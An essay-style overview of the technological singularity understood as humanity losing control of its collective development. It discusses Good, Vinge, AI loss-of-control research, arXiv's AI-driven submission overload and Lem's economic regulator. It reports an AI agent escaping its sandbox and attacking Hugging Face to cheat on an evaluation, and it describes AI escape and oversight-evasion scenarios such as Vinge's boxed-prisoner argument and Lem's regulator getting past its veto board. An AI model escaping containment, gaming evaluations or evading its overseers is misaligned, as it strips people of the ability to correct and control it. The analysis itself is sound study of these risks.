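# The technological singularity as loss of human control over collective development, and the argument from AI opacity

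## What "technological singularity" means, and when it means loss of control

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), changes human civilisation so quickly or so deeply that the patterns of earlier history no longer hold. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at x = 0. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where their equations break down. Writers on technology use it for a break in history, but they have never agreed on what that break would consist of.

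Many writers use "technological singularity" to mean the moment when machines outthink people. Others mean runaway growth, or a future that nobody can forecast. A smaller group means the phase in which AI has replaced people in setting the direction of humanity's collective development, that is, the long-run course of its technology, economy, institutions and culture. We will call this the "control sense." Control here roughly means the ability to set attainable goals, change them and reliably achieve them.

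### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological progress goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technological progress, which seemed to be heading for a singularity beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes the passage as one of the two founding texts of the idea. The passage doesn't mention thinking machines or a transfer of power, and human affairs "as we know them" could end while people stayed in charge of the very different ones that followed.

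Alan Turing had already predicted a loss of control in 1951, without using the word "singularity". He expected machine thinking, once started, to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, so that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". The futurist David Wood quotes these lines in the Transpolitica book chapter *What is the Singularity?*

The statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make,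 provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Later writers often drop the condition, and Sandberg's quotation of the passage stops just before it. Yet it is the only part of the argument that deals with control. If each improvement does make the next one possible, the rest of the argument shows that people would stop being the best inventors, but it leaves open who would decide what to invent. Good's wording is also odd, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and they would already have to trust it to rely on its advice.

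The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge turned these ideas into the modern concept in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He predicted that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and described what would follow as a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

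The comparison is vivid but incomplete, since rabbits had no hand in designing people. Vinge did not rely on it alone. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment about a person locked in a house, with only a thin data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He argued that building strict rules into the machine would not work either, because rules tight enough to be effective would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. The thought experiment assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, which is a large part of what is in dispute. The argument about rules assumes only that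 there are competitors who care more about performance than about safety.

Vinge, however, considered "superhumanity" the essence of the singularity and loss of control a consequence of it. Writers who use the term in the control sense define the singularity by that consequence.

### Four definitions

Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature and remarked that some critics wanted to drop the term because of the confusion. Four definitions matter for questions about control.

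One meaning of "technological singularity" is a capability threshold, which is crossed when someone builds a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking. In principle, people could check this by testing the AI, regardless of what anyone allows it to do.

Another is runaway growth. Sandberg discusses a simple equation for the growth of a stock of knowledge X over time:

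dX/dt = gX^φ

Here g sets the pace and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps produce more. If φ is 1, knowledge grows exponentially but stays finite at every date. If φ is above 1, it becomes infinite at a definite date. For φ = 2, a starting stock X₀ grows as X₀/(1 − gX₀t), so a stock of 1 with g at 0.02 a year reaches infinity after fifty years. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Sandberg reads such results as a sign that the system is about to change regime and that the model will stop applying before that date. The equation describes how knowledge grows, but not who chooses what it is used for.

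The definition closest to the black-hole metaphor treats the singularity as a limit to prediction. In a 1983 essay for *Omni* magazine, Vinge foresaw a transition after which the world would "pass far beyond our understanding", and complained that it already made it impossible to write realistic science fiction about the far future. Wood's chapter also includes unforeseeable outcomes in its definition, along with a radical break in history, AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans" as the trigger, and a duration of at most a decade. However, unpredictability is a weak guide to whether humans have lost control, since people shaped the twentieth century even though nobody in 1900 could have forecast it.

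The remaining sense is a change in who directs events. The nearest entry in Sandberg's list is "phase transition", a shift to a new form of organisation, for example one in which posthuman or artificial intelligences succeed humanity. The list also includes a related idea, the metasystem transition, in which a higher level of control emerges over parts that used to run themselves. Single cells went through one when they joined into bodies. They remained distinct but became specialised and came to depend on the whole.

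Wood's *The Oligarch Control Problem*, a set of notes on the blog dw2 (2025), puts the control sense most bluntly. It defines the technological singularity as the "Loss of Human Decision Power", the point at which superintelligent AI makes all the key decisions about the future of life and no human has any real say. Wood contrasts this with an economic singularity, in which AI does almost all jobs better than people and most of humanity depends on the few who own the machines. Life under those owners might be dreadful, but by Wood's definition the technological singularity would not have happened, because a handful of humans would still make the decisions.

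Everyday definitions tend to blend these meanings. A common one describes technological growth that accelerates beyond human control, and *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) describes AI advancing so rapidly that it "transcends human control and comprehension". The phrase "beyond human control" is ambiguous, because an arms race or a financial panic can escape everyone's control without anything else taking control. The control sense requires both that people have stopped setting the direction of development and that AI has started to set it. Evidence that people have lost control is not in itself evidence that AI has gained it.

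### Where the definitions come apart

Suppose a laboratory builds a system that outperforms every human expert in every field. Elected governments decide which questions it answers and which of its plans to carry out. They sometimes refuse its advice, and when they change their minds, the system works just as well toward the new aim. This society has passed the capability threshold, and its growth may be explosive, yet people still direct events. Drexler thought such an arrangement workable. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the AI company OpenAI, seem to want something similar. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports their proposal that laboratories agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Vinge would answer that the arrangement could not last. His objection is that superintelligence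 leads to loss of control, which makes sense only if the two are different things.

People could lose control over society's direction without a superintelligence. Suppose no AI is better than a competent professional, but AI is cheap and very fast. Banks leave lending to it, ministries leave budgets to it, and media companies let it choose what people read. Each system uses the others' output as its input. Officials keep the right to overrule the systems, but the decisions are too fast and too numerous for anyone to check, and after a generation few people remember how to do the work. The interaction of the systems then determines the society's direction. Researchers call a loss of influence through many small delegations gradual disempowerment.

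Runaway growth is not necessary either. In one of Sandberg's models, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly, as a + bt, so it eventually exceeds the human level without accelerating. That is only a change in ability, and whether machines also gain authority depends on what people and the machines do next.

### Neural networks and agents

Any account of how authority might pass to AI depends on how people make AI systems. Most current systems are neural networks, which are programs built from layers of many simple calculating units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, developers feed in an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word missing. An algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The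 second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written under a mandate from governments, describes a first stage of training that uses billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs they want and penalise others. No programmer writes the model's habits by hand, and the habits are not always the intended ones. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. An AI agent is a model with added software that gives it memory, a web browser and other tools, and runs it in a loop of planning, acting and checking the result. The user states a goal in ordinary language,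 and the agent works out the steps.

### Who intends the change

If AI came to determine humanity's direction, an AI system might have aimed at that result, or some people might have, or nobody might have. Here, a system aims at an outcome if its behaviour keeps working toward that outcome and finds another way when the first is blocked. Aiming in this sense doesn't require an inner life. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant abilities purely by outputs and their effects, without assuming consciousness, and Wood likewise leaves self-awareness out of the definition.

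Research on AI risk usually uses a different distinction, between active and passive loss of control, which only partly matches the previous one. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) introduced these terms to a wide audience. In active scenarios, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, whether or not someone designed or instructed them to. In passive scenarios, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or that leave people little incentive to attempt it.

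| Who intends the shift | How it might go | Closest class in the *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | The system gets round its overseers to keep pursuing a goal that conflicts with theirs | Active, unintended by people |
| Some people | Someone designs or instructs a system to undermine human control | Active, by design |
| Some people | A government or electorate openly gives AI authority, and the AI carries out the mandate | None fits well |
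| Nobody | Organisations lean on AI decisions until no one checks them | Passive |
| Nobody | One widely used system changes what people know and want as a side effect of its task | Passive, loosely |

In an open handover, people choose to give AI control, without anyone undermining their oversight or drifting into dependence, so it is debatable whether this counts as a loss. It still counts as a singularity in the control sense, because AI would then decide the direction of collective development, even though people had consented.

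Researchers have mostly studied the active scenarios in the top row. The 2025 report noted that active, unintentional scenarios had received the most interest from researchers. Bengio and colleagues confine their 2026 chapter on loss of control to active scenarios, covering passive ones in a footnote and partly in a separate chapter on human autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, considers only scenarios that are both active and unintentional. This focus is partly for practical reasons, since an experimenter can watch a model switch off a simulated monitor in an afternoon but can't reproduce a society's slowly growing reliance on AI in a laboratory.

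The two uses of "loss of control" also differ in scale. Bengio and colleagues mean AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. In the control sense of the singularity, humans lose control of the course of civilisation. An escaped agent that nobody could shut down might do great damage without determining that course. Conversely, every AI system in the world might obey its owner exactly while their combined actions took civilisation in a direction no person had chosen. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found that existing definitions of loss of control varied so widely that some covered failures of present-day systems and others only superintelligence. It proposed three grades (deviation, bounded and strict) according to how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to stop. Only the strict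 grade comes near the scale of a singularity. The closest match in the risk literature may be Anthony Aguirre's term "control inversion", which means that the AI comes to control its human controllers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes the term in its list of definitions.

### Why the phase may have no first day

In Vinge's most dramatic version of the singularity, somebody switches on a machine and the world is transformed within hours or days. A singularity in the sense of loss of control could happen that suddenly, but it could also be gradual. Suppose a country makes a thousand kinds of important decision and hands one kind to AI each month. At the beginning people direct the country's affairs, and after eighty-odd years they no longer do. The difference between the two situations is clear, even though no single month marks the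 change.

The word "settles" is a second source of vagueness. AI might make most of a society's decisions for years before people became unable to take them back. Either change could count as the start.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, writes in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that loss of control is "most likely to emerge gradually rather than instantaneously", as models gain influence over social and economic life and over decision-making. This is a forecast, since nobody has yet observed a complete case. If it is right, claims about when the singularity began will be hard to test.

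In an August 2026 letter to investors, for example, the leaders of the payments company Stripe wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity", as quoted in *The silicon god delusion*. They had seen a bend in long-run trends, such as a jump in the creation of new firms. TechSpot (2026) drily supposed that Stripe was not using the usual definition. Stripe was using the growth definition, with a start date fixed by convention. A count of new firms does not show who or what decides where the economy is going.

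### The word in 2025 and 2026

By then the word had moved from science fiction into corporate letters, largely through Altman. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the singularity would happen "bit by bit", along a smooth curve of progress that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He called AI's help with AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. The essay describes growth, but people in it go on adapting and wanting new things, and society decides the "broad bounds" within which everyone uses the technology. If the singularity means humans losing control, it had not occurred in the world Altman described.

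Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) collected statements from other AI leaders. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity, Elon Musk declared "We are in the Singularity", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred to speak of "the AI exponential". Axios defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. It saw this self-improvement loop beginning to close, though people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

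The control sense entered the argument in July 2026, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. That same month Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, put the claim to Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group. Jackson accepted that escaping a sandbox would be part of a singularity, but said the other part would be AI "setting its own goals and intents" and sustaining itself, and "that didn't happen at all". The models had pursued a task that people gave them, in a way nobody expected, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson's test is reasonable for loss of control that an AI intends, but it would miss the passive kind, where systems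 may keep to their assigned tasks throughout.

A few writers now explicitly use "the singularity" to mean a loss of human control. *I've Started Saying “The Singularity” Without Irony* (2026) uses the term to mean, among other things, the process of "becoming an AI-directed civilization". The Institute for Security and Technology's interview *Q&A: An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* raises the same concern without using the term, warning against a future in which AI systems, "rather than human judgment, shape critical decisions about our collective future".

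Altman's own use of the term has changed too. Sanders reports that on a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity". Altman had put it past the event horizon eighteen months earlier, and inside the singularity in July. That order makes no sense unless the word's meaning changed, and the rest of the interview suggests that it may have. Altman was not confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and wanted governments to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Altman's reason was that "Things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control".

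## What it would mean for humanity to control its own development

People can lose control over humanity's development only if they have some to begin with, and whether they do depends on what control over something so large would involve. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even authors who discuss loss of control at length rarely explain what control is or what people would be losing. The paper's own account draws on engineering, management and cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves.

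### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set goals and then reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that someone wants. It must be plausibly attainable, so nobody can be in control of travelling faster than light. It must also be something that would not happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. Because success must be reliable, someone who aims to win the lottery and happens to win is not in control of the outcome.

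Most of the literature is about whether people can restrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues ask whether people can still get the things they care about, such as a dependable supply of food. A society could leave a great deal to machines and still get them.

Control, on this account, has four requirements. The first is the ability to set goals and change them, because people may need to give up a smaller goal in time to achieve the larger one it serves. For example, a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport can take another road, book a later flight or, if a storm is forecast at the destination, cancel the trip. A tourist who insists on the original route may lose the whole holiday.

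Control also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and then measures again to detect the effect. The deciding step depends on a reasonable model of how the surroundings will respond. Without one, action can make matters worse, as when a microphone is in front of its own loudspeaker and each round of amplification feeds the next.

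Even a perfect control loop can't keep a house warm if the heater is too weak for a blizzard. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, expressed this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety, which says that a regulator needs enough different responses to meet the disturbances it faces. In a simple version, there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With twelve disturbances and three responses, the regulator can produce the same outcome for at most three disturbances, so if only one outcome is acceptable, it fails for at least nine of the twelve. Speed also matters, because a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year can't control it, however powerful the boiler. Chin and colleagues also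 distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in practice, since a strong heater locked at half power is no better than a weak one.

The last requirement is that the goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company wants parcels to arrive on time, and it depends on drivers who have their own aims. A driver's wish to learn the guitar matters to the company only if practice cuts into the working day. When drivers' aims do affect the work, the company can use rules and bonuses to align them with its own. Tighter alignment often reduces the variety of possible responses, so a driver bound by strict rules has fewer ways to deal with a closed road.

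People can be in control of some goals and not others. Chin and colleagues write control as a function f(g, s), which returns "yes" if g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. People are in control of a goal if the function returns "yes" for some system available to them. They can control a goal without controlling every smaller goal within it, as a shepherd with a good dog controls where the flock goes without controlling each sheep. Similarly, people could control the course of civilisation without controlling every invention or company, so long as they could still change its overall direction.

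### Humanity as a whole

Chin and colleagues apply their framework to individuals and organisations, and then to the whole human species, which it fits least well. Humanity has no central authority, no stated objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge as billions of people argue, trade, and imitate and persuade one another. Chin and colleagues suggest that control at this scale is a collective capacity to set and revise the goals that determine which future people will live in.

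Some institutions do part of this work. The United Nations set the Millennium Development Goals and later the Sustainable Development Goals, and most of the world's governments joined the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Critics call such bodies slow, but Chin and colleagues think the slowness may be useful because it gives people time to find out whether a new goal is good for them. That is a fair defence of caution in choosing goals, but it is hard to reconcile with requisite variety, because a process that needs ten years to respond is too slow to contain a disturbance that doubles in size every two years.

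Their example of a loop that worked at this scale is the effort to protect the ozone layer. Scientists detected that chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals, were thinning the layer. Governments agreed to ban them, and once the bans took effect, the layer began to recover. It would not have recovered if people had done nothing, so the case meets the definition. It also shows that control does not require a world government. But the problem was unusually easy to solve, since few companies made the chemicals and industry could develop substitutes. By contrast, most people would rather live without war, but no species-level loop has reliably prevented it.

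Humanity has relied for its requisite variety on having many peoples and institutions that do things differently and make unrelated mistakes. Suppose ten governments judge a new danger independently, and each has a one in ten chance of getting it wrong. The chance that all ten get it wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten instead rely on the same AI model, and it has the same one in ten chance of error, the chance that they all get it wrong is one in ten. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to large language models. This figure measures how concentrated the supply is, not how much judgement people have given up, because not all customers use the models for important decisions.

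Chin and colleagues' framework accepts goals that nobody has stated and that an observer infers from behaviour. The field of mathematics, for instance, appears to aim at discovering mathematical truths, although nobody gave it that aim. Applied to humanity, this method can become circular. If whatever civilisation moves toward counts as its goal, then humanity always achieves its goals, and even a warming climate counts as a success. Humanity could not then lose control even to an AI that directed everything, because the AI's direction would look like humanity's choice. Testing whether people control their development therefore requires evidence of what they want that is independent of the outcome, such as treaties, votes or surveys.

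### The loop at arXiv

arXiv is tiny compared with humanity, but it offers a rare chance to watch all four requirements under pressure from AI. Scientists use it to post papers before a journal has reviewed them, and volunteer moderators check that each one meets basic standards. The people who run arXiv explained on 1 October 2026, in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), that the time needed to write a paper used to put a practical limit on anyone's output, so moderators had to restrain only the few people far above it. AI tools removed that limit. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026.

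Sensing worked for the total, because staff could count the papers and the nearly 9,000 support tickets that came with them. Judging a single paper is harder. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv was seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", more single studies split into several articles, and more dense papers written by AI. A moderator can recognise these only by reading them.

The people in charge could also set new goals and rules, and did so repeatedly. In late 2025 they stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. In January 2026 they began requiring new authors to have an established author endorse them. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. In May they announced one-year bans for people who submitted AI slop. The October rule limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active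 submissions at a time. Boboris described it as a "stopgap" while arXiv worked out good practice for authors with ever stronger tools.

arXiv still received a record 42,152 papers in October, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The rule limits papers per submitter but not the number of submitters, so 21,076 people submitting two papers each could produce October's total. The limit also applies only to the person who uploads a paper, not to everyone who wrote it, so members of a large collaboration can take turns uploading, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the day after the announcement.

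The cap did not necessarily fail, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it, and reducing the total was only part of its purpose. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a small share of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate part of the moderators' time, so good papers waited for days or weeks. If the cap stopped those authors, moderation may have become fairer while the total kept rising. The time an ordinary paper now waits would be a better test than the total.

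The clearest failure was in requisite variety. Chin and colleagues were already using arXiv as an example of overload in July, before the cap. They connect the overload to Brandolini's law, the rule of thumb that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much effort as producing it. AI further reduces the effort of producing it, while checking depends on volunteers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moderators can handle 35,000 papers a month and 42,000 arrive. The backlog then grows by 7,000 a month. After three months it reaches 21,000 papers, and a new paper has to wait behind about eighteen days of work.

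The goals of the parts also fit together poorly, although that problem is older than AI. Researchers build careers on published papers, so many want to publish more, while moderators want to keep poor work out. Avasthi (2026), who disclosed having drafted the criticism with an AI model, objects that under the cap, moderators' spare time determines how much science enters the record. In Avasthi's view, someone whose AI agents run analyses overnight is still doing human science, because a person chooses the questions. If that is right, some of the extra papers are what the archive exists to share, and the people who run it have been too slow to change its goal. A better filter would not settle this disagreement about what arXiv is for.

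In this episode, thousands of people used AI to do what they already wanted to do, and together they strained an institution that most of them value. No AI system gained control of anything. Chin and colleagues point out more generally that people can lose control through disruption alone, without AI taking it over. The singularity, in the control sense, requires more than disruption. But the overload makes machine moderation tempting, since it would be the quickest way to keep up with machine-written papers. It would restore the missing capacity, but it would also give AI part of the decision about what counts as science. Human control would then depend on whether people could still check those decisions and change the standard.

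### The objection that nobody was ever in control

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that humanity has much control to lose. The economist Jakub Growiec observed in January 2026 that human development has no central steering wheel. Nobody chose the industrial revolution or the growth of cities as a policy for the species. On this view, talk of "losing control" overstates how much control humanity had. Chin and colleagues cite a 2021 work by Lee for the bluntest version of the objection, that people cannot lose control they never had.

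The worry predates modern AI. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner examined the old idea that technology has escaped human direction, and asked what might be true in it without supposing that machines have a will. People adopt each technology for a narrow purpose, but the side effects combine in ways that no person or institution foresaw, and society drifts. Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. In a city built around cars, for example, people come to treat the flow of traffic as a goal. If Winner was right, the first of the four requirements was already in doubt half a century ago, because people's goals were partly shaped by their tools.

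Some social theorists doubt that anyone can control a society at all. In 2025, Watson and Brezovec argued that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it, and called control a "fantasy". They recommend watching how a system works and shaping the conditions around it instead. Chin and colleagues reply that this is close to what they mean by control. A delivery company, for example, controls its deliveries without moving its drivers' hands. The reply is persuasive about what "control" means, but it doesn't show that anyone shapes the conditions of a whole civilisation well enough to reliably get what they want.

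A more substantial reply is that human wishes influenced events even when nobody directed them, because every large institution needed people. Employers needed workers, who could strike or leave. Rulers needed taxpayers, soldiers and, in many countries, voters. People also carried out every order, and used their own judgement in doing so. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. An institution that ignored what people wanted eventually lost their work or consent, or made bad decisions.

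Slavery is the hardest historical case for the idea that being needed gives people influence. Plantation economies depended completely on the work of enslaved people, yet for generations slaveholders overrode almost everything those people wanted. Being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need, and force can prevent them from doing so. Climate change raises a different difficulty, which is that people can influence an outcome by taking part but may still be unable to steer it collectively. The economy that produces the emissions runs on the work and purchases of billions of people, most of whom would prefer a stable climate, and their participation has not given them one.

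The reply supports the claim that people have had some influence over institutions, but not that humanity has been in control by the standard of Chin and colleagues, which requires people to achieve their goals reliably. Institutions could not move very far for very long from what a large number of people would accept, and people could sometimes coordinate well enough to do better, as they did over the ozone layer. This influence is still worth something, but it depends on institutions needing human work and judgement. AI could greatly reduce that need, and people's wishes would then have much less effect on events, even though humanity was never in control in the stricter sense.

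The objection also overlooks that when nobody directed civilisation, only people were in a position to do so. A generation that disliked civilisation's direction could at least try to change it, against the resistance of other people. If AI were setting the direction, a later generation might no longer have that chance.

### Influence now and the chance of losing it for good

That argument compares how much influence people have today with their prospects of keeping or recovering it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give each a symbol. The first, H_agency(t), is effective human influence at time t, and it runs from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). People have influence in this sense when they can shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates, even if they don't supervise every action.

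The second quantity is a probability. Let F be some hazardous process, for instance the steady transfer of public administration to AI. Then

Q_agency = P(people do not permanently lose meaningful influence | F)

and the chance of permanent loss is 1 − Q_agency. F need not be a disaster. It can be a slow institutional change during which people stay healthy and rich.

Two imaginary countries show why both numbers are useful. In the first, parliament still makes nearly every important decision, so H_agency is 0.9. But it has been closing the departments that could run the country without AI, and the people who knew how to do the work are retiring. Suppose the chance of a permanent loss of control is 40%, which makes Q_agency 0.6. The second country has given an AI system sweeping emergency powers after a flood, and H_agency has dropped to 0.2. The law ends the mandate after ninety days, the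 old staff are still in their posts, and Q_agency is 0.98. Judged by H_agency alone, the second country would look worse off, although the first is more likely to lose control permanently.

A low H_agency or Q_agency cannot prove that a loss is irreversible, because H_agency describes a single moment that may pass, and Q_agency forecasts a likely outcome that people may still escape. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a claim of permanence needs separate evidence showing why every realistic way back has closed. Even decades without recovery would not prove permanence, because a long loss can still end.

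Nobody can measure either quantity yet. Sienicki and Sienicki call H_agency shorthand and don't specify how influence is shared among people. This matters in the world David Wood feared, where a few owners of AI make all the decisions. H_agency would be high there if any human influence counts, but low if the influence has to come from everyone. Q_agency has the same problem and also depends on which process and period the forecaster has in mind, so we can learn little about a century from a ten-year estimate.

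Even so, the distinction helps answer the claim that people never had control, because it explains how humanity could have a great deal to lose without ever having had much control. Suppose the sceptics are right and H_agency for humanity as a whole has never been above 0.3. If delegation to AI brought it down to 0.2, they could fairly say that little had changed, but Q_agency might fall much further over the same years. In the past, the powers that deprived people of influence were human. Dictators died, empires needed soldiers who could desert, and there were usually other societies outside their reach, so people often recovered what they had lost. An AI system does not age, may not need soldiers, and could operate everywhere at once. Recovery would be harder still if people had lost the skills to manage without it. These differences do not establish that AI would be able to hold on to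 such power.

The two quantities also distinguish two points at which a singularity, in the sense of lost control, could begin. H_agency approaches zero when AI comes to make the decisions, and Q_agency approaches zero when people can no longer take those decisions back.

### Three forms of disempowerment

A low H_agency does not show what has happened to people or what is deciding in their place. Chin and colleagues summarise three forms of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguished in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future.

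Disenfranchisement is the form that matches the control sense of the singularity most closely, though not exactly. AI could play the key role while people kept a lesser one, whereas the control sense requires that people no longer settle the direction at all. Domination can occur without a singularity in this sense. A dictator might use AI police to coerce an entire population, but a human would still be choosing that society's course. Incapacitation, which arXiv's overworked moderators experienced in a very mild form, can also occur without one. If AI-driven attacks destroyed power grids and payment systems, people would lose the means to pursue most of their goals, but that would not mean an AI was choosing civilisation's direction.

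The forms can also combine. AI systems that already determined the future might dominate people to keep that role, or people might be too incapacitated to take it back. But people could be disenfranchised without coercion or hardship, while living comfortably, free in their private lives and content with how things were going. They would count as disenfranchised whether or not any AI system had sought the role.

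## How one system could direct a society without intending to

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964; full English translation 2013), the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem described how a machine could come to determine a prosperous society's future without seeking to. The book applies Norbert Wiener's science of control, cybernetics, to whole economies. Lem had taught himself English as a young physician by reading Wiener's *Cybernetics* with a dictionary, according to *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski, 2018).

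### A machine that nobody understands

Lem wrote that people once understood how their tools worked, such as a hammer or a bow. In an industrial society, nobody understands every device, but somebody understands each one, so society as a whole still has the knowledge. Lem expected cybernetics to end this by producing machines that even their designers would not understand. Engineers call such a machine a black box because they know only its inputs and outputs.

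Lem did not think it would be impossible to discover how the machine worked, but nobody would need to, since it would do its job regardless. The brain is already a device of this kind, because someone who jumps over a ditch can't write down the calculations it uses to control the muscles. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, credits Lem with anticipating today's neural networks. Lem expected engineers to evolve intelligent machines instead of designing them, and he thought perceptrons were a promising start. These were early networks of randomly connected artificial neurons that learned to recognise simple shapes such as letters.

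Lem then considered what would happen if a black box ran a business. The cyberneticist Stafford Beer had proposed using a homeostat, a device that keeps chosen quantities steady while its surroundings change, to run a steel mill. W. Ross Ashby had built the first homeostat in 1948. Beer's would have adjusted the mill to every change in the supply of coal, ore and labour, and in the demand for steel. When critics said the design contained no values, Beer replied that a board of owners would oversee the homeostat and make the general decisions.

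Lem thought this reply evasive. If the most efficient way to run the mill involves layoffs or lower pay, the homeostat makes moral decisions just by running it. The owners could insist on approving each decision, but then the mill would no longer regulate itself. If they didn't, the homeostat might, for instance, run the mill so efficiently that it bankrupted every competitor and brought down the national economy. Programming it to follow labour law would protect the mill's own workers, but its cost-cutting could then do more harm to competitors or foreign producers. The homeostat could not warn anyone, because it would have no information about whom its decisions hurt.

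### The regulator and the medicine

An obvious remedy is to put a more powerful regulator above the others. In "The Dangers of Electrocracy", Lem puts one in charge of a national economy. It is programmed to enforce labour law and fair competition, prevent unemployment and keep the standard of living high. Because it learns from its mistakes, it may cause some terrible crises before it succeeds. It eventually stabilises the economy, then calculates that population growth will start to lower the standard of living, perhaps in thirty years.

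The regulator first proposes a crude solution, adding an otherwise harmless chemical to the drinking water to reduce the number of days on which women can conceive. But the program requires the regulator to publish its plans, and a human advisory board uses its veto, which Lem calls a safety brake, to block this one. The regulator then looks for other factors that correlate with slower population growth. It might encourage late marriage or make small families better off.

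Eventually the regulator detects that population growth falls as more people take a certain medicine against tooth decay. No one knows that the medicine alters a gene. The altered gene does nothing on its own but reduces fertility when combined with a second altered gene, which a popular baldness remedy has spread among men. The regulator reports the correlation to the board. The board's scientists test the medicine on animals and find no effect on fertility, because the animals haven't taken the baldness remedy. The board therefore has no reason to object, and the regulator promotes the medicine by every available means.

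An example with invented numbers and simplified genetics shows why the test fails. Suppose that 40% of women carry the first altered gene and 30% of men carry the second. If couples form at random, both partners carry their gene in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of couples. If all those couples stay childless, births fall by 12%. Earlier, when only 10% of women carried the first gene, births were down by 3%. Each further ten percentage points of women with the gene removes another 3% of births, a pattern that a simple statistical program could find. None of the animals carry the second gene, so their births would not fall in this way however many the scientists tested.

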